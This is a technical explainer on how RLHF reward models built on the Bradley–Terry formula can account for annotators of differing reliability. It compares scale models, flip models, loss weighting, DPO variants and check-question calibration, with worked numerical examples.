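# Modelling annotator reliability in the Bradley–Terry preference model

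## How reward models learn from comparisons, and how annotators err

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their output. Most of these judgments are pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. To turn the picks into numerical scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. The ordinary form of the model treats every pick as equally informative, whether it came from a careful expert or someone rushing through the task, and modelling annotator reliability means dropping that assumption.

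### From comparisons to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a typical comparison from PRISM, a public dataset. Two language models were asked who the South African president is. One answered Jacob Zuma, and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer. The training record contains only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Developers collect data in this form largely because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

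The standard pipeline has three stages. First, developers take a language model already trained to predict text and fine-tune it on example answers that people wrote. Second, they collect comparisons and fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by a single output. Third, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation, trains the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. Developers subtract from the reward a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model, because the scores are reliable only on text similar to what the annotators compared.

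*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied this pipeline to summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only been trained to imitate examples. Because the language model learns the annotators' preferences only through the reward model, training also rewards it for reproducing any errors the reward model learned from the labels.

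### The Bradley–Terry formula and its loss

Call the two responses A and B, and let the reward gap Δ be the reward of A minus the reward of B. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that an annotator picks A as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A gap of 0 means a coin toss. At a gap of 1 annotators pick A 73% of the time, at 2 they pick it 88% of the time, and at 3 the figure is 95%.

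Developers fit the reward model by minimising, over all the labels, the log-loss

loss = −log σ(reward of the chosen response − reward of the rejected response)

If the current reward gap Δ between A and B is 1, the loss is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for a label favouring B. During training, each label for A raises the gap in proportion to 1 − σ(Δ), here 0.27, and each label for B lowers it in proportion to σ(Δ), here 0.73. If 73 of 100 annotators pick A, these effects cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the gap stays at 1. The fitted gap is therefore the share of annotators who chose A, expressed as log-odds.

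Real datasets rarely have 100 labels for a pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that each response usually appears in only one comparison, which is far too little data to estimate a separate score for every response. Reward models still work because they predict the score from the text, so what they learn from one response carries over to similar ones.

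Preference probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model depend only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding 5 to both rewards leaves every probability unchanged, as does adding any amount that depends only on the prompt. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and developers fix the zero point by convention. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, shifted the rewards so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0.

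Doubling every reward does change the model's predictions. For two responses whose rewards differ by 1, the probability of choosing the better one rises from 73% to 88%. The unit of reward thus depends on how noisy the annotators are, and the ordinary model assumes the same noise level for everyone. Sun and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that each response has one fixed true utility, and that an annotator perceives this utility plus a personal bias and picks whichever response then looks better. They also assume that the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, with the same spread for every annotator and every pair. Under these assumptions, a specialist and a distracted novice both choose the better response 73% of the time when the gap is 1. Some versions of the formula set the noise level with a number β that multiplies the gap, but standard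 practice keeps β fixed too, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) observes.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early system that allowed for mistakes. People compared short video clips of simulated agents, and the researchers assumed that every annotator had the same 10% chance of answering at random. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate even on obvious pairs, whereas σ(Δ) approaches certainty as the gap grows. The adjustment caps the predicted probability at 95%.

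### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, trains the language model on the comparisons directly. It starts from a known result about the third stage of RLHF. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the trained model gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref for the model before this training. For any reward function, the model that best trades reward against the drift penalty satisfies

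reward(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

The last term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula because both responses answer the same prompt. The remaining reward gap is written entirely in terms of the language model's own probabilities and goes into the log-loss above. Here β is the strength of the drift penalty, not annotator reliability, although the literature confusingly uses the same letter for both. DPO removes a network and a reinforcement learning loop, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry loss and therefore the assumption of uniform noise.

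### Four ways for a label to go wrong

The reward model is meant to capture the true preference, which is the choice an annotator would make with enough knowledge, time and care. Reliability is how closely an annotator's labels can be expected to follow that preference, and it may vary between annotators or comparisons. Neither appears in the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss finds the Bradley–Terry model that best fits the proportions in which annotators chose each response in a pair, with the most weight on the pairs they compared most often. More data brings the reward model closer to the choices annotators made, but how far those choices are from the true preference depends on why they made them.

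The simplest cause of annotator error is carelessness, such as misreading a prompt or clicking too quickly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected 972 judgments and discarded 151 of them for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other abnormal behaviour. It also asked ten participants to repeat some comparisons after three days. They chose the same response 68% of the time, or 74% where they had first called it much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. These figures come from only 75 comparisons, and some of the reversals must reflect close calls rather than inattention. Random answers move the choice share towards one half. If response A's true reward is 1 higher than B's and a fifth of the annotators choose at random, the share choosing A falls from 73% to about 68% and the fitted gap shrinks to 0.8, but the majority still prefers A.

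Lack of knowledge can do more harm. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts, and found that the workers often preferred responses containing dead links. Annotators who realize they don't know the answer may guess, but those who don't realize it will pick the response that reads better, even if it is false. Reliability can also vary by topic, so the same person may be dependable on recipes but very unreliable on contract law.

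Annotators may also share a bias, the best known being a preference for long answers. Stiennon and colleagues found that length explained about a third of the advantage of their largest RLHF summarization model over its supervised counterpart. They cautioned that a longer summary can be better because it covers more of the post. Where the preference is mistaken, hiring more annotators won't correct it, because they will agree with one another and the reward model will learn the bias with confidence.

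Finally, annotators may have different values or tastes. Two people who read carefully and know the subject can still want different things, without either making an error by their own standards. One of their labels counts as wrong only because a single reward function has to serve both people. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found opposed preferences in 39% and 24% of pairs respectively. Reading samples by hand, they traced 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2 at least partly to how much detail people wanted, while errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%. An annotator may therefore choose the longer answer because of a bias that annotators share on average or because of individual taste, and a single label does not show which.

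### How often annotators agree

Early agreement rates were low. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people chose the best of four responses, so guessing would give 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with their paid annotators only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Stiennon and colleagues responded with training, feedback and a shared chat room. On two-way comparisons, where guessing gives 50%, their annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and annotators with each other 72%. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest pairs to 85% for the best annotators on the easiest.

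Two years later the InstructGPT annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had not taken the screening test, agreed more often, 77.3% of the time. At Anthropic, which did not select crowdworkers by the quality of their labels, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

Current figures for hard material look similar. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had experts with at least a master's degree compare long research reports, with three experts judging each of 5,651 pairs. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was highest on law and lowest on the arts. The researchers had deliberately kept pairs of good reports, which makes the task harder. They treat 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model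 trained on these labels. That looks too low because the final label is a majority vote. If each expert independently picked the better report 83% of the time, two experts would agree about 72% of the time, but a perfect model would match the majority vote 92% of the time. The 92% would be lower if experts were truly split on some pairs.

Some published agreement figures are far higher. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.890 across 40,476 comparisons. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement; the weighted version penalises large disagreements more.) But they calculated it after keeping only the three most similar judgments for each comparison and dropping comparisons where even those three differed widely. For the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), a similar selection helped to raise kappa on helpfulness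 ratings from 0.465 to 0.706. Zhang and colleagues, who put the discarded judgments back, got 0.389 for preferences in HelpSteer2 and 0.268 in MultiPref. Studying reliability requires the unfiltered labels, because the filter removes disagreements that are evidence of how reliable annotators are.

The answer format also affects how often annotators disagree. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators judged 120 pairs and could declare a tie. In 63% of disagreements between two annotators, one declared a tie and the other chose a side. When both chose a side, they agreed well, with a mean kappa of 0.68.

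None of these agreement rates measures accuracy. Two annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly will agree on a pair with a reward gap of 1 only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), so a rate near 70% may reflect close pairs even if every annotator is reliable. A bias that annotators share raises their agreement while lowering their accuracy.

### What pooling the labels assumes

Ordinary training pools all the labels. Anthropic's researchers, for example, treated all comparisons in their dataset as "binary and of equal weight". This makes sense if each pair has one stable preference probability and every label is an equally noisy draw from it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes this assumption as a common abstraction. Under this assumption, disagreement is only noise, and enough labels will average it away.

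Because each label has equal weight, annotators who label more have more influence on the reward model. At one stage about 20 crowdworkers had produced roughly 80% of Anthropic's data, so their habits largely determined what the reward model learned. Annotators also seem to differ in reliability. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports estimated reliabilities for the MultiPref annotators. These average 0.646 and mostly fall between 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing, and 0.8. Some annotators scored below 0.4, but mainly because they had labelled too little for a stable estimate.

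Pooling annotators' labels also works poorly when their preferences really differ. If annotators split evenly on a pair of responses, the model should give both responses nearly the same reward. But when Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on every individual label, the reward gaps on divided pairs were still similar to those on pairs where annotators agreed.

Stiennon and colleagues, however, found that leaving out the annotators who agreed least with others did not improve the reward model. Labels that annotators gave with low confidence improved the model less than confident ones did, but including them still worked better than discarding them. Noisy labels therefore seem to carry some information, which is a reason to weight them rather than delete them.

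## Two ways to write reliability into the Bradley–Terry model

Researchers mostly add annotator reliability to the Bradley–Terry model in one of two ways, both of which make the predicted probability of a choice depend on who is choosing. The scale model multiplies the reward gap by the annotator's reliability. The flip model gives each annotator a fixed chance of reporting the opposite of what they prefer. The two can be hard to tell apart on close pairs, but they make very different predictions on easy pairs. A simpler way to reduce the influence of noisy labels is to multiply each label's training loss by a number between 0 and 1. This loss weighting takes a line of code, but it leaves the Bradley–Terry formula unchanged, so the reward model is still trained on a careless annotator's choices as if a careful one had made them.

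### The scale model

The uniform noise in the ordinary formula amounts to giving every annotator an equally blurred view of the rewards. Sun and colleagues obtain it from errors that follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with one shared scale parameter. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, let the blur differ between people. Their annotator perceives a reward of r + ε/β, where ε is a standard Gumbel error and β is that person's reliability (they write it as γ). The annotator picks A when

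r_A + ε_A/β > r_B + ε_B/β, or equivalently ε_B − ε_A < βΔ

The difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows the logistic distribution, so the probability of picking A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(βΔ)

Many papers call this the Boltzmann-rational model and β the rationality coefficient. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary formula, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes. An annotator with β = 0.25 responds to a gap of 1 as a standard annotator would to a gap of 0.25, and picks the better response 56% of the time. An annotator with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time at the same gap. At β = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the better response approaches 100%, however small the gap.

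A negative β describes an annotator who tends to prefer the worse response. Jin and colleagues derive negative values from an adversary who scores each item as a constant minus its true score, which has the same effect as changing the sign of β. An annotator with β = −3 can tell good responses from bad ones as well as an expert can, and if the sign is known, a learner can flip the labels and use them. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) restricts β to between −1 and 1, where 1 is an ideal annotator, 0 is a spammer and −1 is an adversary. This is mostly a choice of units, since only the product of β and the score gap enters the formula.

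To see what the formula does in training, let y be 1 if the annotator picked A and 0 if they picked B. The derivative of the log-loss with respect to the reward gap is

β[σ(βΔ) − y]

A negative value means that training raises the gap. Reliability appears twice here. The β inside σ sets the target gap, because the effects of one annotator's labels cancel when σ(βΔ) equals the share of times that annotator chose A. The β in front scales the effect of each label, so a random annotator's labels (β = 0) have no effect, and with a negative β a vote for B raises the reward of A.

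Under this model, an annotator's mistakes help the learner estimate how much better one response is than the other. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, point out that a perfectly rational annotator picks A whether A is slightly or vastly better, so the labels reveal only which response is better, not by how much. If a less reliable annotator usually picks A and sometimes picks B, the learner can infer that the gap is small. The Fisher information, the usual measure of how precisely one label pins down the gap Δ, is β²σ(βΔ)σ(−βΔ). At a gap of 1, one label from an annotator with β = 1 carries about as much information as 13 labels from an annotator with β = 0.25. At a gap of 5, the less reliable annotator's label carries about 1.6 times as much information as the other's, because the more reliable annotator picks the better response almost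 every time, whether the gap is 5 or 8. This advantage depends on β being known, which Barnett and colleagues assume.

### The flip model

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, started from a different picture of error. They wanted to rank items using comparisons from paid online workers, some of whom click at random, while others misunderstand the criteria and pick the wrong item most of the time. Their method, Crowd-BT, supposes that a preference first arises from the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The worker then reports it with probability q and reports its opposite with probability 1 − q. There are two routes to a label for A: the worker prefers A and reports it, or prefers B and reverses it. Adding the two probabilities gives

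P(A preferred to B) = qσ(Δ) + (1 − q)σ(−Δ)

Since σ(Δ) = 1/2 + 1/2 tanh(Δ/2), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, the same formula can take the form

P(A preferred to B) = 1/2 + (q − 1/2) tanh(Δ/2)

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses a version of this form with a separate q for each comparison. In the flip model, lower reliability pulls the predicted probability toward one half after the S-shaped curve is applied, whereas in the scale model it shrinks the score gap before the curve is applied.

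At q = 1 the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. At q = 1/2 the probability is one half whatever the reward gap, so the labels have no influence on the rewards. At q = 0 every label counts fully as its opposite. Luo and colleagues also use q = 1/2 for ties where the interface forced the annotator to choose.

An annotator's accuracy approaches q on very easy pairs but can be well below it on close ones. At a gap of 1, an annotator with q = 0.9 picks the better response only 68% of the time, because the preference they set out to report is itself a noisy draw that favours the better response 73% of the time. Because q cannot exceed 1, the flip model cannot describe an expert who is more decisive than the Bradley–Terry formula predicts.

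Random guessing is a special case of the flip model. If an annotator guesses with probability g and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry model, half of the guesses match the preference on average, so q = 1 − g/2. The 10% guessing rate in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* therefore corresponds to q = 0.95 for every annotator. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) instead fits the guessing rate to data, and notes that the earlier paper did not explain where the 10% came from. Guessing alone cannot bring q below 1/2, which requires an annotator who misreads the instructions or intends to mislead.

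With P for the probability of choosing A, the derivative of the log-loss with respect to the gap is

(2q − 1)σ(Δ)σ(−Δ)(P − y) / [P(1 − P)]

This simplifies to σ(Δ) − h, where h is the probability that the annotator really preferred A, given the label and the current gap. In the ordinary model, h is the label itself, 1 or 0. In the flip model, it depends on how plausible the label is. Suppose the reward model currently puts A ahead by 5 and an annotator with q = 0.9 votes for B. There is a 94% chance that this person preferred A and misreported it, so the label pulls the gap down with a strength of only 0.05, compared with 0.99 in ordinary training.

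Under the flip model, a contradictory label therefore pulls hardest at a moderate gap. For q = 0.9, the pull peaks at 0.50 when the gap is about 1.1 and then fades. Under the scale model, it keeps growing with the gap and levels off at β. The flip model thus gives little weight to labels that contradict a large gap, which is useful when they are misclicks but dangerous when the reward model is wrong.

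### Close calls and misclicks

Suppose a hurried annotator picks the better response 56.2% of the time when the gap is 1. The scale model reproduces this figure with β = 0.25, and the flip model does so with q = 0.635. With these values, the two models make very different predictions for the same annotator on easier pairs.

| Reward gap | Ordinary model | Scale model, β = 0.25 | Flip model, q = 0.635 |
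|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 67.9% | 62.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 77.7% | 63.3% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 92.4% | 63.5% |

As pairs get easier, the error rate falls towards zero under the scale model but only to 1 − q under the flip model. The scale model therefore suits errors caused by difficulty. If an annotator errs because two responses are hard to tell apart, the errors should disappear once one response is plainly better. The flip model suits misclicks, reversed rating scales and annotators who aren't reading, since a misclick is as likely on an obvious pair as on a close one. The *Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likens a constant error rate to Huber's contamination model, a standard statistical model in which a small fraction of the observations come from another distribution.

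Errors caused by ignorance are harder to assign to either model. A novice comparing two answers about contract law may see no difference between them, even though one is right and the other is wrong and the true gap in quality is therefore huge. If the novice knows some facts and guesses about the rest, the error rate has a floor that remains however large the gap, even without accidental misclicks. A single β per person would wrongly predict that the novice becomes more accurate as the legal error gets worse. One remedy is to let reliability depend on the question as well as the person. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) does this within the scale model by giving each annotator a function β that takes different values for different comparisons.

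Researchers have argued about which formula is more natural. Jin and colleagues object that flipping departs from the idea of noisy perception behind the Bradley–Terry model, and that Crowd-BT does not easily extend to rankings of three or more items. Their own model extends to them because a person who perceives each item with error can sort any number of items. That advantage matters little for reward models trained only on pairs. On the other side, Chen and colleagues objected that an earlier model, which treated annotator quality as a variance, could not separate spammers from people who get things backwards. The criticism is fair because a variance cannot be negative, but it does not apply to a β that can take either sign.

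Nothing forces a choice between the two. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built simulated annotators for testing reinforcement learning methods, and their simulator draws a preference from the scale model and then flips it with probability ε. In the notation used here the combined formula is

P(A preferred to B) = qσ(βΔ) + (1 − q)σ(−βΔ), with q = 1 − ε

Their experiments tested each kind of error separately. One annotator had β = 1 and never misclicked. Another had perfect judgement but misclicked 10% of the time, so was right 90% of the time however large the gap between the options. The two learning algorithms they tested did not model annotator error, and often did poorly with both annotators.

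Using the scale model when the flip model is correct can distort the fitted gap much more than the reverse mistake. Suppose a careful annotator who follows the ordinary model and the hurried annotator from the table label a pair with a true gap of 5 equally often. If the hurried annotator misclicks, with q = 0.635, and the developer uses the scale model with β = 0.25, the fitted gap is about 3.6. If the hurried annotator instead has trouble with close pairs and the developer uses the flip model, the fitted gap is about 5.2. In the first case, the scale model predicts that the hurried annotator will be right 78% of the time on such an easy pair, but the actual rate is 63%, so the fit shrinks the gap. In the second, the hurried annotator is right 78% of the time rather than the predicted 63%, but that person's labels on an easy pair have little influence on the flip model's fit.

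### One pair, two annotators

Loss weighting differs from both formulas, as an example with one pair of responses shows. Suppose response A's true reward is 1 higher than B's, and a careful annotator and a hurried one each label the pair the same large number of times. The careful annotator, with β = 1, chooses A 73.1% of the time, and the hurried one, with β = 0.25, chooses A 56.2% of the time.

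Ordinary training pools the labels. Together they favour A 64.7% of the time, and the gap that predicts this share is about 0.60.

Now weight the losses by reliability, 1 for the careful annotator and 0.25 for the hurried one. The derivative of the weighted loss is w[σ(Δ) − y], so each label pulls less hard but still pulls towards the same target. The fitted gap now matches the weighted share,

(73.1% + 0.25 × 56.2%) / 1.25 = 69.7%

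which corresponds to a gap of about 0.83. That is better than 0.60 but still too small.

For the scale model, training stops where the average pulls cancel:

[σ(Δ) − 0.731] + 0.25[σ(0.25Δ) − 0.562] = 0

At Δ = 1 both brackets are zero, so the model recovers the true gap. The annotators no longer disagree, because a gap of 1 implies that one of them chooses A 73.1% of the time and the other 56.2%.

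No positive weight could have achieved this. The weighted share always lies between 56.2% and 73.1%, so the fitted gap stays below 1 unless the hurried annotator's weight is zero, which discards their labels. If the hurried annotator had labelled the pair alone, weighting would have had no effect, because multiplying every term of a loss by 0.25 leaves its minimum in the same place. The fitted gap would have been 0.25 with or without the weight.

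There is also no sensible weight for an annotator whose labels are usually reversed. A weight of zero discards the labels, and a negative weight rewards the model for predicting them badly. Because predictions can always get worse, the loss then has no minimum. The table compares the options.

| Method | Probability of choosing A | Derivative of the loss | Reliable | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
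| Loss weighting | σ(Δ) | w[σ(Δ) − y] | w = 1 | w = 0 | no valid weight |
| Scale model | σ(βΔ) | β[σ(βΔ) − y] | β = 1 or more | β = 0 | β below 0 |
| Flip model | qσ(Δ) + (1 − q)σ(−Δ) | σ(Δ) − h | q near 1 | q = 1/2 | q near 0 |

Adding weights to the scale model does little harm. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) use the scale model with signed reliabilities and multiply each annotator's reward loss by a weight proportional to the absolute value of their reliability. They added the weight because the scale model alone gives noisy annotators too much influence early in training, before the estimated reliabilities have separated. In the one-pair example, such a weight would leave the answer at 1, since each bracket is individually zero there. With limited data, it reduces precision somewhat because it discounts the hurried annotator's labels more than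 the information in them warrants.

Recovering the gap of 1 also depends on having the right β. If the developer takes the hurried annotator's reliability to be 0.5, twice its true value, the fitted gap falls to 0.88. If the developer takes it to be 0.125, half the true value, the fitted gap is 1.02. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulated navigation tasks, where overestimating β damaged the learned reward more than underestimating it did. They also proved that the probability the model assigns to a person's mistake under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. The learner therefore has to distort the reward to explain a few mistakes by an annotator assumed to be excellent. They advise erring on the low side when a good estimate of β isn't available. The flip model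 is partly protected from this problem because it never assigns a mistake a probability below 1 − q.

### When a weight becomes a likelihood

Some methods look like loss weighting but work differently. *RE-PO* (2025) infers the probability that each label is correct and uses it as an adaptive weight in training a language model. The effect of such a weight depends on whether the remaining weight goes to the opposite label. Suppose a label for A has a 70% chance of being correct. If training puts a weight of 0.7 on A and 0.3 on the opposite label, the derivative is σ(Δ) − 0.7. This is the same as the flip model's σ(Δ) − h, as long as training keeps recomputing the 70% as the gap changes. If training puts 0.7 on A and nothing on the opposite label, the method is ordinary loss weighting with weights that change during training.

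Some earlier variants of DPO illustrate that recomputing matters. Luo and colleagues compare two that assume a single known flip rate for all labels. Conservative DPO smooths the labels, so with a flip rate of 10%, it counts each label as 90% of a vote for the reported choice and 10% of a vote for the other. Robust DPO (rDPO) instead subtracts the expected effect of flips on the loss. Luo and colleagues show that conservative DPO minimises an upper bound on the exact flip-model loss, while rDPO is an unbiased correction.

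If the true gap is again 1 and 10% of labels are flipped, the share choosing A falls from 73.1% to 68.5%, and ordinary DPO learns a gap of 0.78. Conservative DPO does worse, learning 0.61, because mixing in 10% of the opposite label shrinks the gap a second time. With enough data, rDPO and the exact flip model both recover the true gap of 1. Conservative DPO may still help on small datasets by restraining overconfident predictions.

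### From one pair to a whole reward model

If every annotator has the same β on every comparison, leaving it out of the formula does no lasting harm. With β = 0.25 throughout, pooled training shrinks every reward gap to a quarter of its true size without changing the ranking of responses. In the later reinforcement learning stage, the smaller gaps have the same effect as a drift penalty four times as strong. Developers tune that penalty anyway, so they would probably correct the problem without noticing it.

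This holds exactly only for the scale model. A uniform flip rate shrinks large gaps more than small ones, and no single change of scale can undo that. With q = 0.9, pooled training can't learn a gap above 2.2 from direct comparisons of two responses, however far apart they are. Suppose X beats Z by 6 in true reward, Y beats M by 2.5 and M beats Z by 2.5, and annotators compare only these three pairs. X is truly better than Y by 1, but pooled training puts X about 2.2 above Z and Y about 3.3 above Z, so it ranks Y above X. Comparing every pair equally often would prevent this reversal. Reward datasets cover far fewer pairs, although a reward network that predicts scores from text may partly reduce the problem.

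Uneven reliability does more damage. Suppose experts with β = 1 label all the recipe questions and novices with β = 0.25 label all the contract-law questions. Pooled training learns the reward gaps for recipes correctly but shrinks those for contract law to a quarter of their true size. The ranking of answers to any one question stays the same, since no annotator compares a recipe with a contract, but the language model learns less from the contract-law rewards. If the model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, the better answer's true reward is higher by 1, and the drift penalty has a strength of 0.5, training leaves it giving the better answer 88% of the time on recipes but only 62% of the time on contracts. No single penalty strength can correct the results for both subjects.

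Loss weighting does not help here if the reward model can fit the two subjects separately. All the legal labels carry the same weight, so the weight cancels and the legal gaps stay at a quarter of their true size. The scale model multiplies the predicted gap by 0.25 on legal questions only, which lets the reward model learn the full gap, and the trained language model would then give the better answer 88% of the time in both subjects. This scaling also means that errors in β distort the rewards. If annotators are better than the developer assumed, the rewards in their subject will be inflated.

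Rankings change when reliability varies with the qualities that annotators are judging. Liu and colleagues note that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Suppose there are two features, accuracy and readability, with true values of 2 and 1 per unit. Some pairs differ only in accuracy, which annotators find hard to check, so they label these with β = 0.25. Other pairs differ only in readability, and annotators label these with β = 1. Pooled training learns a value of 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for readability. If one answer is a unit more accurate than another but a unit less readable, its true reward is 1 higher, but its learned reward is 0.5 lower. Weighting the losses doesn't change the learned values, for the same reason as with the legal questions, while the scale model recovers 2 and 1.

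Rankings can also change when reliable and unreliable annotators judge the same pair and favour different qualities. Suppose that experts prefer a short correct answer 73.1% of the time, novices prefer a long incorrect one 60% of the time, and there are three novice labels for every expert label. Pooled training scores the incorrect answer higher by 0.07. Giving the novices a loss weight of 0.25 scores the correct answer higher by 0.36, and the scale model with β = 0.25 for the novices increases that gap to 0.54. This is still well below the experts' gap of 1, because the scale model treats the novices' errors as random, but here they favour the longer answer.

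There is some evidence that this happens with real reward models. The workshop abstract *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* reports that standard reward models often give too much weight to length and to agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness, and that unreliable annotators are a major cause. Its method adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how closely each annotator's feedback is expected to match their true preferences. In a setting where annotators were likely to err, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factuality than existing methods did.

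## Setting reliability from outside evidence

The scale and flip models both need a number, β or q, for every annotator or comparison. Agreement between annotators is a poor guide to this number, because a shared bias also makes them agree more often. Developers can instead include questions with known answers, ask the same question twice, compare annotators' answers with a stronger judge's, or work out in advance which questions people are likely to get wrong. They then set β or q before training and keep it fixed, so that mistakes in the reward model cannot affect it.

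### Check questions

A check question is a comparison for which the developer already knows the better response. The PRISM pair about the South African president would work, since only one response named the right person. Developers mix a few such pairs into each annotator's ordinary work and count how many the annotator gets right.

The simplest use of the count is to exclude people. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) used 933 reviews from 46 contractors with degrees in the relevant subjects. A separate team could exclude anyone who failed attention checks or seldom agreed with the others. It excluded one person besides the 46, and including that person's 14 reviews would have lowered the main measure from 72.4% to 72.3%. Exclusion makes little difference in a qualified, well-paid pool like this one, and it treats everyone who remains as equally reliable.

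A graded reliability comes from solving the choice formulas backwards. If an annotator gets a share a of the check questions right, and the reward gap on those questions is Δ, then

β = log[a / (1 − a)] / Δ

q = 1/2 + (a − 1/2) / tanh(Δ/2)

An annotator who is 80% accurate at a gap of 1 has β = log 4, or about 1.39. The flip model has no solution here, because even an annotator who never misreports (q = 1) is right only 73% of the time at that gap. On easier questions, where the gap is larger, the same 80% accuracy implies a lower β.

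| Reward gap on the check questions | β for 80% accuracy | q for 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | no valid value |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

So the developer has to know the gap, which is hard to measure for a good check question. In principle, experts whose reliability is set to 1 could label the pair many times, and the log-odds of their choices would give the gap. But developers pick check questions on which experts agree, and if all of them agree, the log-odds are infinite. In practice, someone has to assume a gap. In the scale model, the scale of the rewards can compensate for a wrong assumption. If everyone answers equally hard questions and the assumed gap is half the true one, every β comes out twice as large as it should be, and the rewards learned in training are half as large. Rescaling the rewards can't correct the flip model in this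 way, but the estimate of q barely depends on the gap once it passes 3. Very easy questions therefore measure q well, but they are nearly useless for β, because at a gap of 5, annotators with β = 1 and β = 2 would both get almost every question right.

Chance strongly affects scores on short tests. An annotator who gets 16 of 20 questions right has an estimated accuracy of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. At a gap of 1, that puts β between 0.34 and 2.43. With 80 correct out of 100, the range narrows to between 0.90 and 1.87, but the upper end is still about twice the lower. Short tests can also make equally accurate annotators appear to differ. Of 100 annotators who are all 80% accurate, about nine will get 13 or fewer of 20 questions right and about seven will get 19 or more. The formula would give the low scorers a β of at most 0.62 and the high scorers at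 least 2.94.

An annotator who gets all 20 right would have an infinite β, and training would treat any mistake by them as impossible. The usual remedy is a prior, which pulls extreme scores towards a typical value. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of emotion understanding, puts a Beta(10, 2) prior on each annotator's reliability to stabilise estimates based on few comparisons. Applied to check questions, this prior has the same effect as adding 12 earlier answers, ten of them right. The perfect score becomes 30 out of 32, or 94%, and β at a gap of 1 becomes 2.71. But the prior overestimates bad annotators. Someone who guesses and gets ten of 20 right has an estimated accuracy of 62.5% instead of 50%. Since overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it, as Ghosal and colleagues found, a less optimistic prior would be safer for reward modelling.

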